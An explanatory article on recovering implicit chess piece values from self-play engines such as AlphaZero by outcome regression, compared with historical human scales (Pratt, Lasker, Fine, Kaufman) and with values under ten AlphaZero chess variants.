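# Recovering piece values from self-play chess engines and comparing them with human scales

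## What does it mean for a chess engine to value a piece?

A piece value in chess is a number for the worth of one type of piece, usually with the pawn set to 1. Beginners learn the scale 1-3-3-5-9, for pawn, knight, bishop, rook and queen, and use it to decide which trades to make. For decades programmers wrote a similar table into their chess engines, but engines that learn by playing against themselves contain no such table. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented the best known of these, AlphaZero, which started from random play and the rules and reached a superhuman level within a day. Researchers have since estimated piece values for AlphaZero and later engines by fitting a simple formula to game results or to the engine's evaluations, and have compared them with the human scale.

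An estimate of this kind is an implicit valuation, a weight that fits the engine's behaviour but that nobody wrote into the engine. The weight's meaning depends on what the engine computes when it evaluates a position.

### Pieces, exchanges and quiet positions

Each player starts with eight pawns, two knights, two bishops, two rooks, a queen and a king, and wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. The pawn is the weakest piece, although a pawn that reaches the far edge of the board becomes a stronger piece, nearly always a queen. The queen moves any distance in any direction and is the strongest piece.

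The material difference for each piece type is one side's count minus the other side's. A player with six pawns against five and one rook against two has a difference of +1 in pawns and −1 in rooks. Both players always have exactly one king, so the king's difference is always zero and its value cannot be estimated from material differences.

Counting material partway through an exchange is misleading. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) gave the example of a queen trade, in which White is a queen ahead after taking Black's queen, but only until Black recaptures on the next move. Counting material makes sense in a quiet position, where no capture is about to change the balance.

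### Evaluation functions, written and learned

An evaluation function takes a position and returns a number for how good it is for one side. Engines need one because they cannot calculate to the end of the game; Shannon put the number of possible continuations from the starting position at about 10^120. As an illustration Shannon wrote down a weighted sum. With Δ for White's count of something minus Black's, it comes to:

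f = Δpawns + 3·Δknights + 3·Δbishops + 5·Δrooks + 9·Δqueens + 200·Δkings − 0.5·Δweaknesses + 0.1·Δmoves + …

The weaknesses are flaws in the pawn structure, such as two pawns of one colour on the same file, and the moves are those a side can legally make. The king is set at 200 so that its loss outweighs everything else. Shannon wrote the piece values into the formula, so anyone can read them directly from it, such as 5 for a rook. He qualified the scale with the words "other things being equal (!)".

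Later engines kept the design and added terms. Silver and colleagues describe how it worked in Stockfish, the open-source engine that AlphaZero played against. Stockfish turned each position into a long list of features, multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the products. Its developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. A rook's material points differed between the middlegame and endgame, and further tables adjusted them for the square it stood on, so it had no single fixed value. Every term could still be inspected. The sum was accurate only in quiet positions, so a separate routine, the quiescence search, first played out any pending captures and checks.

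A neural network evaluates a position by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called parameters, come from training rather than from a programmer. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines a version of AlphaZero with 20 blocks of these layers, each of which produces 16,384 intermediate numbers. None of the parameters is the value of a rook. Adding a rook to the board changes the output by an amount that depends on where all the other pieces stand.

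Stockfish, which belongs to the older family of engines, no longer has a piece table either. Its developers removed the handwritten evaluation in version 16.1. They trained the network in Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions of positions that they had first scored with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's network receives the board as a stack of 8×8 grids. Each piece type of each side has its own grid, with a 1 on every square where such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Other grids encode the preceding positions and details such as the right to castle. The input distinguishes a knight from a rook but does not indicate that one is worth more than the other.

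From this input, s, the network computes two outputs, which Silver and colleagues write as (p, v) = f(s). The policy head, one of two final sections of the network, produces p, a probability for every possible move. The value head produces v, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's result for the player to move, with a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In tournament scoring, where a draw is worth half a win, v = 0.2 corresponds to an expected score of 60%.

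The program chooses moves using a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. At each step, the search favors moves with a high probability, a good average value and few previous visits. When it reaches a new position, it gets v from the network and adds it to the average for each move that led there. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations for each move and was most likely to play the moves that the search had visited most often.

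Both sides of every training game use the same network. Its parameters start out random, so the first games are nonsense. Each one nevertheless produces a result, z, and training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. The second pulls the move probabilities towards π, the distribution of moves produced by the search, and the third keeps the parameters θ small. Suppose v was 0.3 in some position and the player to move went on to lose. The squared error is then (−1 − 0.3)², or 1.69, whereas a draw would have given 0.09 and a win 0.49. Over many similar positions, the average result is the forecast with the smallest total squared error, so v approaches that average. The improved network then plays the next games, and the process repeats. In chess it ran through 44 million games in nine hours.

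This procedure does not reward material. A player who gives up the queen and mates three moves later receives the same +1 as one who wins without losing a pawn. A rook has value for AlphaZero only as a means to winning. Positions with an extra rook tend to end in wins, and the value head comes to reflect that.

Shannon's paper uses a thought experiment to explain why a piece's worth comes in degrees. Two players of unlimited intellect sit down, look at the pieces, and either one resigns or they agree to a draw. For them, an extra pawn either changes the result or makes no difference, so they would have no use for a scale on which a rook is "worth five pawns". Graded values are useful to players who cannot see the end of the game. AlphaZero is also such a player, and v forecasts the results of games between imperfect copies of it.

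The result z also depends slightly more on the network than the formula suggests. In the training runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, only a fifth of the games had to be played to their natural end. In the others, a side resigned once its own v implied an expected score of 5% or less, so the network's forecasts determined some of the results it later trained on.

### A simple formula in place of the network

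Since there is no table to read, researchers fit one. A surrogate model is a simple formula that imitates a complicated evaluator or predicts results in its place. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, used

g = tanh(w·d)

Here d lists the material differences from the point of view of the player to move, and w lists the weights, one for each piece type. The expression w·d is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its weight. Tomašev and colleagues also included a constant to account for any advantage the player to move has when material is level. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1.

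Take some invented weights: 0.20 for a pawn, 0.60 for a knight, 0.65 for a bishop, 1.00 for a rook and 1.90 for a queen, with the constant at zero. A player who has an extra rook, while the opponent has an extra bishop and an extra pawn, gets a sum of 1.00 − 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.15. The predicted result is tanh(0.15), about 0.15, or 57% of the points. For small sums the curve hardly matters, but for large ones it does:

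| Material difference | Weighted sum | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Rook against bishop and pawn | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| One pawn ahead | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A queen ahead | 1.90 | 0.96 |
| A queen and a pawn ahead | 2.10 | 0.97 |

The extra pawn is worth 0.20 when material is otherwise level and about 0.01 to a player who already has an extra queen. This makes sense because a player who is almost certain to win has little left to gain. A curve that turns a weighted sum into an expected result in this way is called a link function. McGrath and colleagues point out that tanh also suits AlphaZero because it is the last operation in the value head, so the surrogate and the network have the same range.

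Dividing all the weights by the pawn's weight gives 1, 3, 3.25, 5 and 9.5. Researchers usually report only these ratios. The raw weights depend on things that have little to do with the pieces. Replacing tanh with the logistic curve, another S-shaped function, doubles every weight without changing the predictions. More draws also shrink all the weights by roughly the same factor, because they pull the average result towards zero, and Tomašev and colleagues found that AlphaZero drew more of its games when it had more thinking time. Such changes leave the ratios largely the same.

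*Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*, an article on a chess-programming site, fixes the ratios between pieces by using values of 1, 4, 4.1, 6 and 12, and estimates only the scale, which is the steepness of a logistic curve. A surrogate model has to estimate both the ratios and the scale from the data.

The centipawn, the unit in which most engines report their evaluations, has the same problem of scale. It was originally a hundredth of a pawn, so +200 meant an advantage of about two pawns. VandeVondele (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*, noted that once Stockfish's evaluation came from a network, it was no longer related to the engine's old parameter for the value of a pawn. The developers therefore tied the unit to game results. Since Stockfish 15.1, an evaluation of +1.00 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.

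Conventions for converting centipawns into results differ. In *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a Lichess user compared the site's formula with Stockfish's. Under the Lichess formula, 100 centipawns correspond to a winning percentage of 59. Under Stockfish's convention, they correspond to winning half the games and drawing nearly all the others, which gives almost 75% of the points. Teaching notes from the University at Buffalo add that an engine can stretch its scale in any way that keeps the moves in the same order. One can therefore infer little about pawns or results from a centipawn figure without knowing its link function. AlphaZero avoids this problem because v is already an expected result.

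### The average bishop and the bishop on g7

A surrogate model gives every bishop the same average weight, whatever square it is on. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) call this the piece's general value and distinguish it from relative value, which is the contribution of a specific piece in a specific position. They define relative value as E(P) − E(P without x), the engine's evaluation of position P minus its evaluation of the same position with piece x removed.

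The gap between the two can be large. Tang and colleagues show two positions with a black bishop on g7. In one, a chain of white pawns blocks the bishop's diagonal; in the other, the diagonal is open and the bishop takes part in an attack. Their network, trained to predict the values this definition gives when applied to Stockfish's evaluations, puts the blocked bishop at 453 centipawns and the active one at 950. A simpler model that receives only the piece's type, colour and square gives 539 for both.

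Neither kind of number is a piece's true value. Tang and colleagues describe general value as an average over all valid positions, but nobody can compute that average. In practice, researchers average over the positions in the games they choose.

Researchers can estimate piece values in three ways. Outcome regression fits the surrogate model to the results of games, and produced the widely quoted AlphaZero values of 1, 3.05, 3.33, 5.63 and 9.5. McGrath and colleagues used value-head regression, which fits the same kind of formula to v, the network's own evaluation. Removal takes a piece off the board and records how the evaluation or the results change. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, added this to Stockfish to show what each piece contributes to the current position. Because outcome regression doesn't use the value head's output, the AlphaZero values describe how its games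 ended and only indirectly how its network rates the pieces.

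## Where do the human scales come from, and how far do they disagree?

Players and programmers have published more than two dozen scales of piece values, of which 1-3-3-5-9 is the most popular. Most put the knight between 3 and 3.5 pawns, the rook between 4.5 and 5.5, and the queen between 8.5 and 10. AlphaZero's value for the queen, 9.5, is halfway between the well-known human values of 9 and 10.

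### From Modena to Shannon

Chess histories usually credit the standard values to Ercole del Rio, Giambattista Lolli and Domenico Lorenzo Ponziani, three eighteenth-century writers from Modena, Italy. They drew partly on a book Pietro Carrera published in 1617. Lolli already noted in his 1763 treatise that the relative strength of the pieces changes towards the endgame.

Research by Robert John McCrary, printed in Winter's *The Value of the Chess Pieces*, traces the numbers in the modern scale to an 1817 edition of Philidor's chess analysis, apparently the work of Peter Pratt. After 40 pages of mathematics, Pratt arrived at 3.05 for the knight, 3.50 for the bishop, 5.48 for the rook and 9.94 for the queen. He suggested rounding these off, but later authors reprinted all the decimals. The earliest printing of plain 1-3-3-5-9 that McCrary found was in Reuben Fine's *Chess the Easy Way* (1942).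 Fine thought the table good enough for rough calculation and gave a more accurate list of fair exchanges on the next page.

| Scale (pawn = 1) | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt, 1817 | 3.05 | 3.50 | 5.48 | 9.94 |
| Emanuel Lasker, 1905 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 7.83 |
| Fine, 1942 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Alan Turing, 1953 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Bobby Fischer, 1972 | 3 | 3.25 | 5 | 9 |

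Lasker, then world champion, printed 6, 17, 17, 24 and 47, and said that he based the numbers on experience rather than calculation. By 1934 he had moved to 3, 3, 5 and 9 or 10. His *Manual of Chess* gives another set for the early part of the game, in which a knight is worth 4.5, a central pawn 2 and a pawn at the edge of the board 0.5. On that scale, a knight is worth 2.25 central pawns or nine edge pawns.

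The pawn is a problem in other scales too, because its weight is set to 1 and the other pieces are measured against it. A London guide of 1818 gave the queen 95 points, the rook 60, the bishop 39, the knight 37 and the pawn 8, but raised the pawn to 15 if its chance of promotion was counted. The queen's 95 points are therefore worth 11.9 pawns at the lower pawn value and 6.3 at the higher one.

Shannon adopted the values 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 for his evaluation function and listed them among the maxims of good play. He described such maxims as generalisations from many games, with only "a kind of statistical validity". Turing used slightly different values, also in a design for a chess program.

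### Deriving values from the rules

Some authors have tried to calculate the values from the way the pieces move. The usual method places a piece on each of the 64 squares of an empty board, counts the squares it can reach and takes the average. A knight has 2 moves in a corner and 8 near the centre, and its total of 336 moves from all 64 squares gives an average of 5.25. A rook always has 14. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, gives the full list and notes that the calculation dates from the nineteenth century. The pawn's value in the list is 1.75, the average number of squares it attacks, because it attacks two squares from each of the six inner files and one from each edge file.

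| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mobility | 1.75 | 5.25 | 8.75 | 14 | 22.75 |
| Divided by the pawn's | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Common scale | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Excess over the common scale | – | 0% | 67% | 60% | 44% |

The knight's value comes out exactly right, but every larger value is far too high. If the rook is instead the reference piece, at 5, the queen is 8.1 and the bishop 3.1, both close to the usual values, while the knight falls to 1.9 and the pawn to 0.6. Mobility ranks the long-range pieces fairly well among themselves but fails to compare them accurately with knights and pawns.

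One reason is that the count assumes an empty board. In a real game, other pieces block bishops, rooks and queens, but a knight jumps over them. The Chess Variant Pages' *About the Values of Chess Pieces* therefore calls this average the correct measure of mobility for the knight. The count also ignores promotion and the fact that a bishop can never leave the colour it starts on.

H. M. Taylor published a calculation of this kind in 1876. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Point Value* quotes an account of it by the statistician Jack Good, who got it from the geometer H. S. M. Coxeter. If value is proportional to average mobility, the knight, bishop, rook and queen are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, as above. A second version uses the probability that a piece gives a safe check when it and the enemy king are placed on random squares. A check is safe if the king cannot capture the piece, so checks from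 a neighbouring square do not count. Excluding those squares removes an average of 3.5 of the rook's 14 squares, 3.06 of the bishop's 8.75 and 6.56 of the queen's 22.75, but none of the knight's.

The chances of a random safe check are in the ratio 12 : 13 : 24 : 37, or 3, 3.25, 6 and 9.25 with the knight at 3. This is much closer to the values players use. Good's account gives slightly different ratios, 12 : 14 : 22 : 40, or 3, 3.5, 5.5 and 10, the scale that the wiki lists under Coxeter's name. Good approved of the resulting values but thought the modification artificial. That criticism seems fair, because nobody has explained why the chance of a safe check should measure what a piece is worth, and there is little reason to prefer this version to the first except that it comes closer to the known values.

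### Kaufman's two systems

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on chess engines, derived his values from game results. For a 1999 *Chess Life* article, he started with about 925,000 games and kept the nearly 300,000 in which both players were rated at least 2300, roughly master level. He picked out games with a particular imbalance, such as a rook against a knight and two pawns. The imbalance had to last for three full moves, which excluded most exchanges in progress, and he normally required at least 200 such games.

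He measured how far players performed above or below their own ratings instead of comparing raw scores, because stronger players might more often have had one side of the imbalance. When an imbalance favoured the rook but giving the knight's side an extra pawn made it favour the knight, he interpolated between the two results to find the break-even point as a fraction of a pawn. On average, a rook was worth 1¾ pawns more than a knight or a single bishop.

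The resulting values were 1 for the pawn, 3¼ for the knight and the bishop, 5 for the rook and 9¾ for the queen, plus half a pawn for owning both bishops. A knight and an unpaired bishop were equal to within a fiftieth of a pawn. The bishop's higher average value came entirely from the pair, which matters for any formula without a separate term for it. Kaufman's explanation is that two bishops never duplicate each other's function, because they move on squares of different colours, whereas two knights or two rooks often do.

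Kaufman also recommended adding 1/16 to the knight's value and subtracting 1/8 from the rook's for each pawn its side has above five, and doing the reverse for each pawn below five. With all eight pawns, the rook is then worth 4.63 and the knight 3.44, a gap of 1.19. With two pawns, the gap is 2.31. His statistics disagreed with master opinion mainly over the queen, and he told readers who preferred the masters' view to lower its value to 9½.

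His system of 2021 has separate values for positions with and without queens:

| Queens on the board | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Bishop pair | First rook | Second rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 | +0.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 | – |
| One against none | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | +0.4 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 9.4 |
| None | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | +0.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | – |

The queen has no value in the first row because the two queens cancel out, as the kings do. The knight and bishop keep the same values in every row, while the pawn's value changes. If the pawn is instead set to 1 in each row, as researchers do with engines, the knight appears to fall from 4 to 3.2 when the queens come off the board. Kaufman's simplified version for players follows the same pattern, with values of 1-3-3-5 without queens and 1-4-4-6-11 with at least one. The bishop counts slightly more than the knight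 in both sets. Two minor pieces (knights or bishops) therefore balance a rook and two pawns while a queen remains, but a rook and only one pawn once both queens are gone.

Kaufman's later system draws on his experience with engines, so it is not a purely human standard. In emails from 2018, he described testing his ideas in the engines Rybka and Komodo. The tests supported a penalty for each rook or queen beyond the first, but showed almost no redundancy in a second knight. Comparing AlphaZero with the 2021 table is therefore partly a comparison between engines, whereas the 1999 table is based on the results of master games.

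### Programs that learned their own weights

Two decades before AlphaZero's values appeared, Beal and Smith (1997) had a program learn piece values by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (Smith, 1999) describes the experiments in detail. The program evaluated positions only by a weighted sum of material differences, like the one in a surrogate model, so its five weights are the learned piece values.

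All five weights started at 1. In the main experiment the program searched four half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn), played out any captures, and chose at random among equally rated moves. A logistic curve converted each evaluation into a probability of winning. In one run the pawn's weight ended at 0.60, so a lead of two pawns gave an evaluation of 1.2 and a probability of 0.77. After each game, the learning rule, called temporal-difference learning, adjusted the weights to bring each probability closer to the ones that followed it. If positions with an extra bishop kept leading to higher probabilities, the bishop's weight rose.

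Five runs of 10,000 games gave averages of 2.72 for the knight, 3.38 for the bishop, 4.97 for the rook and 11.49 for the queen. In matches of 2,000 games against an identical program using the values 1-3-3-5-9, the learned weights scored 58 or 59%. When Smith had the program choose its moves at random, it learned nothing useful. Even with a very shallow search without captures, it learned slowly and erratically, apparently because it played too poorly to turn an extra piece into a win.

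The values changed a good deal with search depth. At five half-moves the knight was worth only 2.14 pawns and the queen 8.11. Smith attributed the difference between odd and even depths to an evaluation bias for or against the player to move. The unusual weights still beat 1-3-3-5-9 at five half-moves, scoring 63%. The programs in all these matches counted only material.

KnightCap, another learning program of the period, is weaker evidence about piece values because its programmers supplied them, so it did not discover the order of the pieces for itself. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver set every coefficient in its evaluation to zero except the piece values, then let it learn from games on the internet. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in 308 games, which shows how much the other terms contributed.

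Medvedev (2015), in *Point Value by Regression Analysis*, fitted piece weights to the results of almost 3,000 fast games between 32 engines. He left out positions in the middle of an exchange and fitted a logistic curve to the material differences. He then did the same for the games of individual players.

| Source of the weights (pawn = 1) | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
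| Self-play, four half-moves | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 |
| Self-play, five half-moves | 2.14 | 2.49 | 4.06 | 8.11 |
| Self-play, six half-moves | 2.91 | 3.49 | 5.08 | 10.68 |
| Games between 32 engines | 2.88 | 3.45 | 4.80 | 10.77 |
| Magnus Carlsen's games | 2.13 | 2.43 | 3.52 | 7.86 |
| Adolf Anderssen's games | 2.86 | 2.89 | 5.31 | 10.13 |

Carlsen was world champion at the time, and Anderssen was one of the best players of the mid-nineteenth century. Medvedev suspected that humans use extra pieces less effectively than engines do, though he conceded that a model based only on material might be misleading.

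### Advice, a term in a program, or a forecast

These scales were made for different purposes. Fine's table helps a player decide whether to make an exchange. Only comparisons between groups of pieces matter for that decision, so a rough scale works well with a few added rules about rooks and minor pieces. An English book of 1837 gave values for a narrower purpose, setting the odds when a stronger player starts the game without a piece. The book warned that a piece's worth during play depends on the situation.

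In a program, a piece value is one of several terms, and its proper size depends on the others. Shannon's formula gives 5 points for a rook, 3 for a knight, and 0.1 for each legal move, so a rook with 14 moves adds 6.4 points and a knight with 8 moves adds 3.8. A formula fitted to material alone has no mobility term, so its piece weights also include the average benefit of mobility.

Medvedev's experiment shows that piece values can forecast well without making an engine stronger. He put the weights fitted to the engine games into his own engine, GreKo, whose existing scale was 1-4-4-6-12. Its strength hardly changed, and in some tests it fell. He thought this was because GreKo's search used thresholds suited to the old values when deciding which lines to abandon, so the search would also have needed retuning.

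Piece values that predict results may also differ from the values a player should use when deciding on exchanges. Pav points out that better players win both more material and more games, so part of the correlation between having an extra rook and winning comes from the skill of the player who won the rook. The correlation still helps predict who will win, but a player considering an exchange needs to know how much the rook itself will contribute. The queen value of 7.86 fitted to Carlsen's games is a predictive value, so it doesn't imply that Carlsen would give up a queen for eight pawns.

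## How were AlphaZero's piece values obtained?

The AlphaZero values come from a study of chess variants by Tomašev and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They trained AlphaZero on classical chess and on nine versions that each changed one rule, to find out which versions would make good games for people. Players new to a version would not know what its pieces were worth, so the researchers estimated piece values from AlphaZero's games. They also estimated values for classical chess as a comparison, and those became the well-known ones.

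### Ten thousand games for each rule set

For each rule set, the researchers trained a new network for a million steps, using the same settings. Each engine then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. The piece values come from the one-second-per-move games.

Without added randomness, AlphaZero would play nearly the same game every time, because its search nearly always chooses the same move in the same position. The researchers therefore picked each of the first 20 half-moves at random, favoring moves the search had visited more often. After that, the engine always played its most visited move. Nobody removed pieces or set up unequal positions, so every material imbalance in the data arose through play.

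### Fitting six weights

The formula is the surrogate model g = tanh(w·d), with five piece weights and the constant as a sixth. Each position comes with z, the result for the player to move on the scale from −1 to 1. Tomašev and colleagues looked for the weights that minimise

ℓ(w) = average of (z − g)²

over the positions, and then divided them by the pawn's weight.

To illustrate the fit with invented numbers, suppose that in 1,000 positions the player to move is exactly one pawn ahead, and wins 300 times, draws 640 times and loses 60 times. The average result is 0.24, which is the single forecast with the smallest squared error for these positions. If the constant is zero, the pawn's weight must be 0.245, because tanh(0.245) = 0.24. In another 1,000 positions the player is exactly one rook ahead, and wins 900 times, draws 80 times and loses 20 times. The average result is now 0.88, which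 requires a weight of 1.376. The rook is therefore worth 1.376 / 0.245 = 5.6 pawns, although the average result with an extra rook is only 3.7 times as high as with an extra pawn.

Real games contain many combinations of material differences, and one set of weights has to fit them all. Some combinations affect a piece's fitted value much more than others. With the pawn's weight from the example and AlphaZero's published ratios, raising the queen from 9.5 pawns to 10 would change the forecast for a player who is ahead by only a queen from 0.981 to 0.985, which hardly affects the squared error. For a player with a queen against two rooks, the same change would move the forecast from −0.41 to −0.30. The queen's fitted value therefore depends much more on positions where the opponent has comparable material in return. Positions with level material affect only the constant.

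### Results rather than evaluations

The piece values come from a regression on game outcomes, which does not use the value head's output, v. Tomašev and colleagues also describe v in the same passage, as background, and call the regression's function, g, a simplified evaluation function. This may be why later accounts confuse g with v.

Tang and colleagues write that DeepMind, the company that built AlphaZero, derived the values from the effect of piece counts on "AlphaZero's predicted game outcomes", but the outcomes were actual ones. *Bishop vs Knight*, a Lichess blog post, gives the right formula and target but attributes the values to AlphaZero's neural network and describes them as growing more accurate as the engine plays itself. The six weights are not part of the network, and the researchers fitted them to completed games. The 2022 version of the study, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*,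 is clearer on this point, describing "a linear model trained to predict game outcome".

The confusion is understandable, because Silver and colleagues trained v on game results too, with the same squared error. There is also an exact relation between fitting results and fitting evaluations. Let m be the average result over all positions with the same material difference, such as the 0.24 for an extra pawn in the example. Then

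average of (z − g)² = average of (z − m)² + average of (m − g)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the weights, so fitting g to the results is equivalent to fitting it to m. If v also averages to m over the positions with each material difference, then fitting g to v on the same positions, again by squared error, gives the same weights. The two regressions can disagree only if the network's forecasts are wrong on average for some material differences, or if the researchers use different positions or a different measure of error.

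The value head's forecasts are likely to differ somewhat from the results of the games used to estimate the piece values, because it was trained on different games. In classical chess, White scored 54.1% in the self-play games at the end of training, 51.8% in games played at one second per move and 50.8% in games at one minute per move. Forecasts that matched the training games would be slightly off for the one-second games.

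An engine's errors in valuing pieces do not pass directly into the weights either. *Comments on piece values*, by the Lichess developer ubdip, explains that an engine that overrates a piece and makes bad exchanges to get it tends to lose, and the regression uses only the game results. To test this, ubdip gave Stockfish a completely random evaluation but left its search intact, had it play, and fitted piece weights to the results. The knight came out at 1.83 pawns, the bishop at 2.18, the rook at 3.56 and the queen at 5.09. This is the usual order, even though the engine's evaluation did not distinguish a queen from a pawn.

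The sizes are far too small, however, which ubdip attributes to the low quality of the games. Outcome regression measures what a piece is worth to the particular players in the games, so AlphaZero's network affects its piece values indirectly, by guiding the search that chooses the moves.

### How many positions, and how precise?

It is unclear how much data went into the fit. Tomašev and colleagues write in their section on piece values that they used "the 10,000 AlphaZero self-play board positions" from an earlier section, but that section describes 10,000 games, and their introduction to the results and their conclusions also refer to games. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* mentions only "fast-play AlphaZero games", without a number. The median classical game at one minute per move lasted 68 moves by each side, so 10,000 games of that length would contain about 1.4 million positions.

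This matters less than it seems to, because all the positions from one game share a single result. If a player wins a rook on move 30 and the game on move 70, that game contributes about 80 positions with an extra rook, all with the same result. On either reading, there are at most 10,000 independent results for each rule set, and games in which material stays level throughout have no effect on the piece weights.

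Tomašev and colleagues do not report margins of error for the piece values or how well the formula predicts results. They were more careful with their other findings. For instance, they used the same fast games to calculate a probability of at least 99.9% that chess without castling has a lower draw rate than classical chess. Refitting the formula to many random selections of whole games would have given margins of error for the piece values.

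Another experiment by ubdip suggests how much such estimates can vary. In *Finding the value of pieces*, ubdip fitted a logistic version of the formula to 100,000 positions from engine games and got 3.16 for the knight, 3.28 for the bishop, 4.93 for the rook and 9.82 for the queen. The fit excluded positions in which the last move was a capture or a promotion, which Tomašev and colleagues do not mention doing. Later ubdip doubled the data and separated the positions by the number of pieces on the board. With more than 16 pieces left, the rook was worth 4.01 pawns. That value rose to 4.57 after ubdip added games in which a new piece, moving like a king, replaced one of each side's knights or bishops. The new piece may account for part of the change, but a shift of more than half a pawn is a reason to give little weight to the second decimal of AlphaZero's values, and perhaps to the first.

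### The values under ten rule sets

Two of the altered rules concern castling, a move that takes the king to safety and brings out a rook. Another concerns stalemate, which is normally a draw and occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. Most of the other changes give pawns new moves. In classical chess, a pawn can move one square forward, or two on its first move, and captures diagonally.

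| Rule set | Change from classical chess | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | – | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | No castling at any time | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never advance two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemating the opponent wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
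| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may also move one square back | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from their second or third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also move one square sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

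The pawn is worth 1 in every row. In the last four rows, where pawns are more mobile, the other pieces are worth fewer pawns, which Tomašev and colleagues attribute to the pawn being stronger. Their counts of how often AlphaZero used the new pawn moves support this explanation. AlphaZero made at least one of the new two-square advances in 94% of the fast Torpedo games and promoted a pawn with one in 28.7%. In Pawn-sideways, where the other pieces' values fall furthest, sideways pawn moves made up 11.4% of all moves.

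McGourty (2020), in *AlphaZero, Vladimir Kramnik and reinventing chess*, reproduces one of Kramnik's examples of what a sideways pawn move can do. White has a pawn on b7, one step from promotion, against a rook, and would lose this endgame under the normal rules. In Pawn-sideways, the pawn steps across to c7. When the rook follows it to the c-file, the pawn steps to d7, and White wins because Black cannot stop it from becoming a queen.

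Pawn mobility does not explain the whole table. Pawn one square is the only version in which pawns are less mobile than usual, so the other pieces should be worth more pawns there. The queen is, by 0.12, but the knight, bishop and rook are all worth slightly less than in classical chess. Perhaps losing the two-square move matters little, since a pawn can make it only on its first move, and the remaining differences are noise. In Stalemate=win, the rook and queen fall to 4.76 and 8.96 although the pawns move as usual. This may be because stalemate often saves a player who is a single pawn down in an endgame, so without that defence an extra pawn wins more games and its weight goes up.

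### Counting in knights

On the pawn scale, the queen appears to lose more than a third of its value in Pawn-sideways, falling from 9.5 to 5.92. Yet the queen moves exactly as before. Dividing each row by the knight's value instead of the pawn's gives a different picture:

| Rule set (knight = 1) | Pawn | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.33 | 1.09 | 1.85 | 3.11 |
| Pawn-back | 0.38 | 1.08 | 1.76 | 3.54 |
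| Semi-torpedo | 0.37 | 1.08 | 1.72 | 3.05 |
| Torpedo | 0.44 | 1.09 | 1.59 | 3.16 |
| Pawn-sideways | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.66 | 3.29 |

Measured in knights, the queen is worth slightly more in Torpedo and Pawn-sideways than in classical chess, and the bishop's value hardly changes. The pawn's value rises from a third of a knight to more than half. The queen therefore appears to lose value on the original scale mostly because that scale measures pieces in pawns, and pawns are worth more in these variants.

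Ratios alone cannot prove that the pawn gained value, because they would be the same if the pawn had kept its value and the knight, bishop and queen had each lost roughly 40% of theirs. The raw weights cannot prove it either, because they also depend on how many games end in draws. But the rule change gave new moves only to the pawn, so a gain in the pawn's value is the obvious explanation.

The rook's value falls from 1.85 knights in classical chess to 1.59 in Torpedo and 1.66 in Pawn-sideways. Judging from Kramnik's endgame, this may be because rooks are used partly to stop passed pawns, which are harder to stop in these variants. However, the rook's value is higher in classical chess than under any of the other nine rule sets, whether measured in pawns or in knights. It is worth only 1.61 knights in Stalemate=win, where pawns move normally. Part of the fall may therefore come from a classical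 estimate that is somewhat high.

The choice of reference piece can also determine whether a set of values resembles the usual human scale. *Bishop vs Knight* describes a 2023 study in which Gupta and colleagues fitted weights to 553,631 games between people on Lichess. Using the final position of each game and setting the pawn to 1, they got 2.09 for the knight, 2.30 for the bishop, 3.18 for the rook and 6.22 for the queen, which is far from the usual scale. When they set the knight to 3 instead, the same weights became 1.43 for the pawn, 3.30 for the bishop, 4.56 for the rook and 8.92 for the queen, and only the pawn looked out of place.

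### The human scale as a check on the method

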